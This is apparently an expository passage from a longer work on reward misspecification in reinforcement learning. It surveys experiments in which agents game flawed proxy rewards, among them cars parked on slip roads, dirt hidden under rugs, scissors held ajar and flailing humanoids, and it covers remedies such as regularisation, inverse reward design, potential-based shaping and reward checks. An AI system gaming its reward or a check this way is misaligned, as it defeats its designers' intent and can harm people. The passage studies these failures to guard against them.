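Riverraid was one of four simulated environments in which Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents do worse under a flawed reward. In the others, an agent drove some of the cars on a road, set the level of social distancing during a COVID outbreak, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. The team wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments. Some gave a term the wrong weight, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured traffic only near a junction. The team trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

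They measured capability mostly by network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. As checks, they also varied the length of training in Riverraid, how precisely cars could accelerate, and the amount of COVID testing, which determined how well the agent could observe the outbreak.

On five of the nine proxies, more capable agents had a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. The clearest case involved cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks joined the traffic and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never joined. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway could go faster, but the people in the stopped cars could not complete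 their journeys.

In the COVID simulation, the proxy reward counted public health and the economy but ignored political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, while few people were visibly ill, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored badly on the true reward because the public might resent restrictions that had no obvious reason. A government could reasonably prefer the larger network's policy, so whether it counts as misbehaviour depends heavily on what the designers chose to call the true reward.

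The insulin environment shows this dependence even more clearly. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward measured what a patient with little money would spend on insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used more insulin, which raised the total cost. When Laidlaw and colleagues reused the environment, they made health the true reward and chose a proxy that put saving money first.

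Longer training had a similar effect with a Riverraid reward that is not among the five. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. Giving cars finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly the same.

A designer who compares the two rewards before training may get no warning, because in most cases they were positively correlated, even for the trained agents. Pan and colleagues also built automatic detectors that compared each agent's choices with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent in at least one setting, on a scale where guessing gets 50. The abrupt drops make this lack of warning more worrying, because results from small networks would not have predicted them.

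The experiments show that a reward can look adequate with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one. Five out of nine is not an estimate of how often flawed rewards cause harm, because the team designed the proxies to be flawed and chose environments with competing aims.

Laidlaw and colleagues later repeated three of the environments and found the same collapse. They also tested a remedy, a penalty for visiting states and taking actions that the base policy rarely does. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, where values closer to zero are better:

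| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the penalty, the same flawed proxies produced policies better than the base policy in all three environments. The drivers in the base policy almost never stop forever on a slip road, so the penalty strongly discourages doing so. The method still requires a tolerable base policy and a choice of penalty strength. For the table, Laidlaw and colleagues picked the strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer without access to the true reward could not do. However, they also found that the method worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

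*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against the worst reward that is still consistent with the known correlation, and reports better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

The best objection to the claim that optimisation worsens misbehaviour is that it also makes agents better at their tasks. In the Lego experiment, stacking a brick earned four times as much reward as flipping it, so better optimisation would have moved the arm away from flipping. Stronger training favours whichever behaviour earns the most reward, including the intended behaviour when it earns more than the loophole.

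Experiments on language models support this. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that solved problems properly for part of their training and then went back to exploiting the reward. On easier problems, one of two small models never relapsed, but the other did. The experimenters then limited how many correct answers per training step could influence the model. The lower the limit, the sooner both models relapsed. The relapse therefore depended on how much reward the models could earn by solving problems properly, and not on the length of training alone.

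Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that most recorded cases of reward hacking have been harmless and that designers can usually patch a reward after seeing it fail. They argue that patching stops working when an agent is capable enough, because there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They calculate how much information a fixed reward must contain about the designer's wishes before a perfect maximiser is safe:

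bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could, if it tried, bring about the outcome it is most likely to achieve. D measures how far the safety threshold exceeds the value an agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal. When p is small, the reward has to rank a long list of fallback outcomes correctly, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

The bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal is worth 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to provide. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive figures by supposing that a single safe outcome could take terabytes to identify. Their basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although they argue that the bound stays large when similar outcomes have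 similar values.

They also prove a more encouraging result about limited agents. Under a mild condition, some combination of reward and optimisation strength does better than acting in ignorance, however little information the designer can give. This fits the recommendation example, where moderate optimisation raised true utility before further optimisation reversed the gain.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

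Restraining the optimiser does not change what the reward means. A robot could instead treat the written reward as incomplete. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Inverse Reward Design* that a written reward is evidence about what the designer wants, but good evidence only about the environments the designer had in mind.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. The designer writes the weights w̃ with a training environment M̃ in mind, while the weights that would express the true wishes are w*. The designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in M̃:

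P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The vector φ̃ contains the average feature counts of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, so w* · φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour. The number β expresses how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some weights w are the true ones:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

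P(w) is the prior, the probability of those weights before the robot receives the written reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, which corrects for weights that would give almost any behaviour a high reward.

In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The robot then has to cross a map where 5 per cent of the squares are lava. If it optimises the reward exactly as written, it may drive straight through the lava, because the reward doesn't penalise it.

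The formula treats lava differently because no path on the training map crosses it. The lava entry in φ̃ is therefore zero, and it would have been zero whatever reward the designer had written. The lava weight cancels out, so the robot is as uncertain about lava after reading the reward as it was before. If weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely under the prior, they are still equally likely afterwards.

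Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If it maximised its expected reward, it would act on the average of the possible weights, which in this example is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible weights and choose the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample. Some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it.

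This worked reliably when the robot could recognise each kind of terrain. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and had no lava detector. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers, but it did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and targets. In that case, the robot had to infer weights on the 50 numbers from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels, and those labels are not a weighted sum of the numbers.

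To use the method, the designer has to provide not only the reward but also a record of the training environments, a value for β, and a prior that includes something close to the true reward. The worst-case calculation also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can change which path looks safest. The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

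Inverse reward design protects only what was missing from the training environment. It assumes that the written reward produces the behaviour the designer wants in that environment. If a vase stood on the shortest route during training and the designer overlooked it, the written reward would lead the agent to break it, and the method would treat this as evidence that the designer doesn't mind broken vases.

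Later versions reduce the designer's work without removing it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment, then combined the rewards using the same kind of inference. People took 51.4 per cent less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments, and the robot's shortfall from the best possible behaviour in new environments was 69.8 per cent smaller. In the grid-world study, however, participants saw the correct path and only had to find weights that produced it, so they did not have to think of anything a designer might forget.

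*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses forgetting more directly. Its system searches a large collection of environments for those where the true reward is most uncertain, then prompts the designer to revise the reward for those environments. In a simulated driving task, this exposed difficult situations sooner. Someone still has to build the collection and include the kind of situation that will cause trouble.

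### Penalties on side effects

A designer who cannot list everything worth protecting might tell the robot to change as little as possible. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this works perfectly if the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The designer writes a proxy that equals true utility with those attributes fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that a robot would find it hard to hold a large and unknown set of attributes fixed.

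Practical proposals therefore penalise change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never existed, and to penalise large differences. Other researchers have tried to use demonstrations to learn which changes to penalise.

The coffee robot example shows why the size of such a penalty is awkward to choose. Suppose the short route breaks the vase on the fourth step. Without a penalty, the short route's return is 0.590 − 0.387 = 0.203 higher than the careful route's. Discounting multiplies a penalty on the fourth step by 0.9³ = 0.729, so the penalty must be at least about 0.28 to make the careful route better.

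If the designer doesn't know about the vase, the penalty has to apply to every change, including those the robot makes when it delivers coffee by the careful route. Suppose the robot uses up coffee on step 5, opens a door on step 8 and leaves a cup in the office on step 10. With a penalty of 0.28 for each change, the discounted penalties total 0.28 × (0.656 + 0.478 + 0.387) = 0.426, which is more than the discounted delivery reward of 0.387. The short route also has a negative return, so the robot does best by staying where it is.

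The designer can exempt the changes that a delivery requires, but only by listing them. Someone must also decide which other changes count, which is the difficulty the fridgeons illustrated. Comparing the result with a world without the robot also requires a model of what would have happened in that world.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. If it never sacrifices an attribute the proxy omits except to improve one the proxy includes, the person can guarantee progress by always including the attributes that currently matter most, provided the world changes only slightly between updates. The person then doesn't have to write a complete reward in advance, but does have to keep writing new ones and know each time which attributes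 matter most.

### Explicit constraints

A constraint limits some quantity, and the agent maximises its reward within that limit. For the coffee robot, a limit of zero broken vases makes the 10-step route the best available, whatever the discount factor. The designer still has to think of the vase, but no longer has to decide how much coffee it is worth. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights.

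In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and one bin. A robot has 40 steps to clean up. It can carry dirt to the bin one patch at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward uses a cheap sensor to count squares that look clean, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

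Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts and found that their sensor scores were almost the same. One policy covered all the dirt, delivered none, and got the maximum score of 24. The other delivered dirt to the bin as intended and averaged 23.9 on the sensor, with 3.6 patches in the bin.

An agent trained on the proxy for 500 episodes learned to cheat. Its final policy scored 23, covered two patches and delivered none. To remedy this, Osei subtracted 2 from the reward whenever the agent covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. An agent trained this way for 800 episodes also scored 23, but it delivered two patches and covered none.

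The remedy did not remove every exploit. Osei reports that the second agent no longer abandoned dirt, but also gives its total cost for the episode as 1. Since the agent covered nothing, that cost must come from a patch it picked up and never delivered. The figures for the first agent are also slightly inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 clean squares, so a score of 23 means that three patches disappeared from view, but Osei counts only two.

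Osei also proves that in this grid, over a whole episode,

proxy gain = dirt delivered + cost

where the cost counts each covered patch and any patch still in the robot's hands at the end. Every patch that vanishes from the sensor has been delivered, covered or kept, so the equation must balance. It follows that a strict limit of K on the cost would guarantee that the amount delivered is at least the proxy gain minus K. Osei did not train an agent with a strict limit, and used the fixed penalty of 2 instead.

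In the equation, subtracting the cost once from the proxy gain leaves the amount of dirt delivered, which is the true reward. Osei subtracted it twice, which leaves the dirt delivered minus a further penalty for each patch covered or kept. Osei points out that the agent never received the true reward during training. However, the cost signal it did receive contained the same information when combined with the proxy. To write that signal, Osei had to know both ways of cheating and be able to detect them, and a designer who could do that could have rewarded deliveries directly.

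The constraint alone was also not enough to teach the robot to clean. Covering dirt takes a single action, but delivering it takes a long sequence that the agent was unlikely to find by chance. Osei therefore supplied 20 demonstration episodes in which dirt was delivered rather than covered, and these made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards those of the agent without the penalty. The agent was trained on only one fixed layout, so the experiment did not test whether the penalised agent would clean a different room.

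## Rewards written as numbers

Osei's robot needed demonstrations to learn to deliver dirt. A designer without demonstrations usually adds terms to the reward, such as a bonus for each step that seems to lead towards success and a penalty for each unwanted outcome. The designer has to choose a number for every term, and the right number depends on the other terms, the discount factor and the layout of the environment.

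### Shaping and the loops it creates

Suppose the designer of the coffee robot sets γ to 0.99 and adds a shaping reward of 0.1 for every step that shortens the remaining route to a delivery. Steps that lengthen it earn nothing. The robot can step forward, step back and step forward again, collecting 0.1 on every second step. If only a delivery ends the episode, doing this forever has a return of

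0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 5.03

The 6-step route earns 0.95 for the coffee and 0.59 for its six bonuses, for a total of 1.54. The policy that earns the most reward therefore never delivers the coffee.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and ride to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the agent learned to ride in circles near the start. Knox uses a grid version, with a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The return is the number of moves towards the goal, which an agent can increase without limit by moving back and forth without reaching the goal.

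Whether a bonus creates a loop can depend on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, stepping back and forth earns 0.53, less than the 1.06 earned by the 6-step delivery. A designer who found the bonus safe at 0.9 and later raised γ to 0.99 would create the loop without changing the reward.

Subtracting 0.1 for each step backwards removes most of the profit, but not quite all of it. The step back comes after the step forward, so discounting shrinks the penalty slightly more than the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cancels exactly. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

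F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so in a task that never ends only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

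For the coffee robot, let the potential be −0.1 times the number of steps still to go, which makes it −0.6 at the start and 0 after the delivery. A first step forward now earns about 0.105 and a step back from there loses about 0.094, so the robot still gets immediate guidance. The returns at γ = 0.99 are:

| Policy | Delivery reward only | With 0.1 for each step closer | With potential-based shaping |
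|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver by the 6-step route | 0.951 | 1.536 | 1.551 |
| Step back and forth forever | 0 | 5.025 | 0.600 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |

The careful 10-step route also gains 0.6, so its total reward is still slightly lower than that of the route over the vase. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward, including those that its specification gap allows.

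The cancellation is incomplete if a time limit cuts the episode off. The last potential then remains in the sum, and its size depends on where the robot is. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 avoids this. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that in endless tasks the shaping preserves the whole ranking of behaviours if they share the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, some choice of potential will reverse the order. Knox notes that designers often overlook the method's assumptions.

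*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any change to the reward, other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based shaping reward, may make an inferior policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and his co-authors traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that did not come from a potential.

Published work seldom uses the safe form of shaping. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used shaping and 2 more arguably did. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep their distance or steer straight, and one penalised changing lanes. These behaviours often accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

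Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself or discussed whether the shaping left the best policy unchanged. Only one described a drawback. Its reward kept the cars in the middle of the track, so they did not take the best line.

### Choosing the weights

A penalty for breaking the vase, unlike shaping, is meant to change which policy is best, so the designer has to get its size right.

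Return to γ = 0.9. When the vase broke on the fourth step, the penalty had to be at least about 0.28. Now move the vase one square nearer the start, so that it breaks on the third step. Discounting multiplies the penalty w by 0.9² = 0.81, and the 10-step detour wins if

0.590 − 0.81w < 0.387

which means that w must be above 0.251. A designer might try 0.3, watch the robot go round the vase, and consider the matter settled.

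In a second building, the shortest careful route takes 14 steps and has a return of 0.9¹³ = 0.254. The penalty there has to be above 0.415. With a penalty of 0.3, the route over the vase has a return of 0.347, so the robot breaks the vase. In general, if the detour takes n steps and the vase breaks on step k of the 6-step route, the penalty must satisfy

w > (γ⁵ − γ^(n−1)) / γ^(k−1)

Both n and k depend on the building. The designer could not have found the problem by watching the robot in the first building, because every penalty above 0.251 leads to the same route there. The designer can infer from good behaviour on one map only that the penalty is above that map's threshold.

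A penalty above 0.729 makes breaking the vase on the third step of this route worse than never delivering, so the robot will prefer a detour that avoids the vase, however long. But large penalties cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the careful 10-step route passes close to the vase on its third step, with a 1 in 100 chance of knocking it over. A penalty of 50 then lowers the expected return by 0.81 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.405, more than the 0.387 that the delivery adds, so the robot does best by never setting out.

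Knox recommends rewards whose return has a plain meaning. If the robot loses 1 per step until it delivers, without discounting, the return is minus the delivery time. A vase penalty of 6 then means a vase is worth six steps of delay. The robot would go round the vase in the first building, where the detour adds four steps, and break it in the second, where the detour adds eight. Breaking it is a failure only if the designer thinks a vase is worth more than eight steps. The designer can at least consider that question, whereas the 0.3 depended on the discount factor and the vase's position as well as its value. For driving, Knox and colleagues propose a currency as the unit of reward.

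### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues tested the weights in published driving rewards by comparing two imaginary scenarios. In one, the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. They assumed that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards they had studied in detail allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

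In a lecture, Knox imagines a car that earns 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for crashing. If it crashes after four stretches, it scores 3, while a parked car scores 0. One of the published rewards gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed more than offset a collision.

The other two rewards put the trips in the right order but might still favour reckless driving. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculated the level of risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. They call this the indifference point. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, the indifference point is the p for which

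G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the return. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Then 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues convert this to a distance, counting half a trip for the one that ends in the crash:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Under this reward, a car making 10 km trips scores better by driving than by staying parked if it averages more than 55 km between crashes.

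"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares the results with police-reported collisions in the United States. It multiplies the collision rate for 16- and 17-year-olds by 37 to get a rough estimate of how often drunk drivers of that age crash. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as this estimate.

Police reports omit many minor collisions, so the comparison somewhat favors the human drivers. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say readers should not judge as real driving. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. These are reasons to distrust the exact factor of 2,000, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimate were far off.

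A stricter standard requires a much larger penalty. With the same 10 km trips and a reward of 10 for success, a designer who would accept at most one collision in 500,000 km needs a crash penalty of about 500,000 instead of 50. A penalty this large can fail for technical reasons. For example, some training software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, which would give a collision and an arrival equal weight. Knox's lecture lists clipping among the hazards of reward design.

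A heavy penalty for crashing can stop the car from learning at all. Early in training almost every trip ends in a crash, so the algorithm correctly finds that the car should not move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they argue that the task should not change with the learner's skill. They suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

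"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers it reviewed, and suggests trial and error may be the reason. A designer who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the reward. All eight teams that described their design process to the researchers had tuned their rewards this way.

### How experts choose the numbers

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people do this tuning. The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had worked with reinforcement learning or taken a thorough course in it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a task called Hungry Thirsty.

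The agent in this task moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the aim is to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, expresses the task exactly.

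Booth and colleagues checked the rewards themselves by calculating the best policy under each one and comparing it with the best policy for the true task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. A reward had to work for every arrangement, so the other 16 (53 per cent) failed to encode the task.

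One participant set the reward at −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. When the food and water are in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and remain hungry, earning 0.5 per step. The food can be nine steps away on the smaller grid, and the chance of becoming thirsty on the way is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 per cent. When they are in neighbouring corners, the journey can take only three steps, which makes it worthwhile. As with the vase penalty, whether the reward specifies the right task depends on the map. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

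They traced many of the mistakes to a misunderstanding of what a reward does. 83 per cent of participants ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed and assigned numbers accordingly. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. That participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under the resulting rewards was to drink forever. The ranking may be sensible for single moments, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good state that the agent can stay in indefinitely may be worth more than an excellent one that takes effort to reach.

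Only 30 per cent of participants commented on how rewards accumulate, and noticing the problem did not always prevent it. One participant who gave a reward of 0.5 for being either hungry or thirsty, but not both, also remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would keep collecting it at the water.

Booth and colleagues also found that participants overfitted their rewards, meaning that a reward suited one way of training but not others. They counted a reward as overfitted if the same person had earlier tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked for at least the easy arrangements, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted.

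This 68 per cent is weaker evidence than the 53 per cent. The test counted differences as small as 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, an average of only 4 steps per 200-step episode. It also replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings with standard ones. Still, some differences were large. With one algorithm, a participant's earlier reward led to about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while the one they submitted led to 0.2.

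A larger computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained a simple algorithm on 5,196 rewards, each a set of four numbers, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the true task. They then changed γ from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Someone who tunes a reward by watching one agent may therefore learn little about how the next agent will behave with it.

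Although the available algorithms could learn from the exact reward, 97 per cent of participants shaped theirs.

### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

Most people who give instructions to a robot will have no training in reinforcement learning. The 15 people who wrote goals and rewards for Rani and colleagues were not AI experts either. They watched videos of a robot or car performing each task, and had to write a reward and a goal (a list of facts that must be true at the end) that would both produce the same behaviour.

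Participants wrote correct rewards in 21 of 45 attempts but correct goals in only 8. The goals were often wrong because they included facts that were true only partway through the task. A reward can include credit for an intermediate step, so it suited people who described the task as a procedure. When Rani and colleagues repeated the study with five new people and videos that highlighted when each fact stopped being true, 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards were correct. The first result therefore depended partly on how the videos presented the task.

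People still preferred goals. In the original study, 87 per cent found goals easier than rewards, and participants took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward. Overspecification remained more common than underspecification in two follow-up studies, where every correct goal and reward contained more than necessary.

The study does not show that novices write rewards as well as Booth and colleagues' experts. The novices had to reproduce one behaviour in one setting with no randomness, while the experts needed a reward that worked for twelve arrangements of food and water. Most of the experts also succeeded on the easy arrangements.

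### Rewards written by language models

A language model can try many more rewards than a person, and in 2024 a system called Eureka used such a search to find rewards that outperformed hand-written ones. Most methods of this kind follow the same loop as human trial and error. In Eureka, a language model reads the task description and the simulator's source code and writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains a policy on each reward, keeps the reward whose policy has the best task score, and gives the model a summary of the results to use in revising the code. Other methods have the model divide the task into subtasks first.

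*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs iterative reward design methods under the same conditions. The paper compares six published methods and two of its own on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Most searches trained 40 policies. The paper also tests 30 design choices separately, only four of which clearly improved the scores.

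Two members of the team then watched video clips of the trained policies to see whether high scores reflected the intended behaviour. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural the behaviour looked. For a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's target score. In all nine, the humanoid moved forward by flailing, which the raters judged unnatural.

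Reinforcement learning sometimes finds strange solutions even when ordinary ones score just as well, so the team also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's hand-written reward. For walking, it multiplies scores for upright posture, forward speed and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take steps.

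Most of the methods used this benchmark reward to choose among the language model's rewards. In these systems, a model that writes better reward code will produce policies that exploit the benchmark more successfully. The designer still has to write the score used to select the training reward, even though the model writes the reward itself.

A designer who needed only forward motion might not consider flailing a failure. The failure is harder to dispute in the case of a simulated robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on a benchmark reward that included terms for contact force, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

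The human study was small, and both raters had co-written the paper. They agreed less about naturalness than about completion, although nearly all their ratings of the humanoid were at the bottom of the scale. Across all tasks, 15 per cent of the clips they rated high for completion looked clearly unnatural.

Some methods replace the benchmark score with a second model that judges from videos whether the policy completed the task. This avoids the benchmark's loopholes but introduces others, because a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. Human ratings of completion had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores on simple tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks that involved caring for a patient. The model's judgements differed most from the benchmark scores for the policies that scored highest.

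More rounds of revision do not necessarily bring the reward closer to what the designer meant. The BIRD team measured the difference between the generated rewards and the benchmark's reward on the same behaviour. The search improved the policies, but on the tabletop tasks the difference grew slightly over five rounds. How close a reward was to the benchmark's also did not predict how well its policy scored.

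Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, estimated how often generated rewards go wrong on 20 tasks for simulated robot hands. They examined rewards from Eureka and from URDP, a later method that also tunes the weights statistically. They classified 10.4 per cent of Eureka's rewards and 4.7 per cent of URDP's as specification gaming, in which the agent earned a high reward but failed the task. Another 21.2 per cent of Eureka's rewards and 12.6 per cent of URDP's gave no useful signal, and the agent learned almost nothing.

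In one task, the hands had to open a pair of scissors. The language model included a reward for the scissors being open, and the agent held them slightly open and kept collecting it. Booth and colleagues saw people make the same mistake of rewarding a state in which the agent can remain without finishing the task.

These percentages describe the rewards that the methods generated, many of which a search would discard after testing. They also come from a team promoting a competing method. That method uses experiments on other tasks to find which reward terms affect success, and a language model then leaves out the terms that do not. Rewards written this way led to an average success rate of 85 per cent on six new tasks. When the language model had to guess from the task description which terms mattered, success fell to 9 per cent. The description therefore lacked much of the necessary information,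 or at least the model could not extract it.

### Checking a reward before using it

A designer can find some faults in a reward without training an agent. Knox and colleagues compare the crash and the parked car by adding up the rewards from two imagined trips. For faulty behaviour that has already appeared, they suggest comparing its return with that of a version changed just enough to remove the fault. If the faulty version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

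Yang and colleagues tested rewards on recordings from a real robot. For each of three tasks, people controlled the robot remotely and produced 25 successful attempts and 25 failures. A good reward should score each success above each failure. Rewards that a language model had written from the task description and source code alone ranked 54 per cent of success-failure pairs correctly, barely better than chance, while rewards written with Yang and colleagues' method ranked 96 per cent correctly.

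The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns such comparisons into a single number. A person ranks several recorded behaviours, called trajectories, and the designer calculates the return of each. The coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

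Their example uses the same returns as the indifference calculation: 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It also includes a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash. The gamble's expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The other five pairs are in the right order and there are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

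The coefficient counts every pair equally, however serious the mistake. Here the score is fairly high, at 0.67, even though the one pair in the wrong order determines whether the car sets out with a 1 in 10 chance of crashing. A designer therefore needs to look at which pairs disagree as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All of them could see an "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories. They chose the reward that led to better policies 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it. The ranking came from the true measure of the task, so it had none of the errors or omissions that a person might introduce.

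Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners chose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One author had watched pairs of landings and marked the better one in each pair. Five participants saw the return of each landing under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards reached the landing pad 20 per cent of the time for participants who saw only the returns and 63 per cent for those who also saw the coefficient.

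The groups were so small that the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The work also remained slow. Participants with the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

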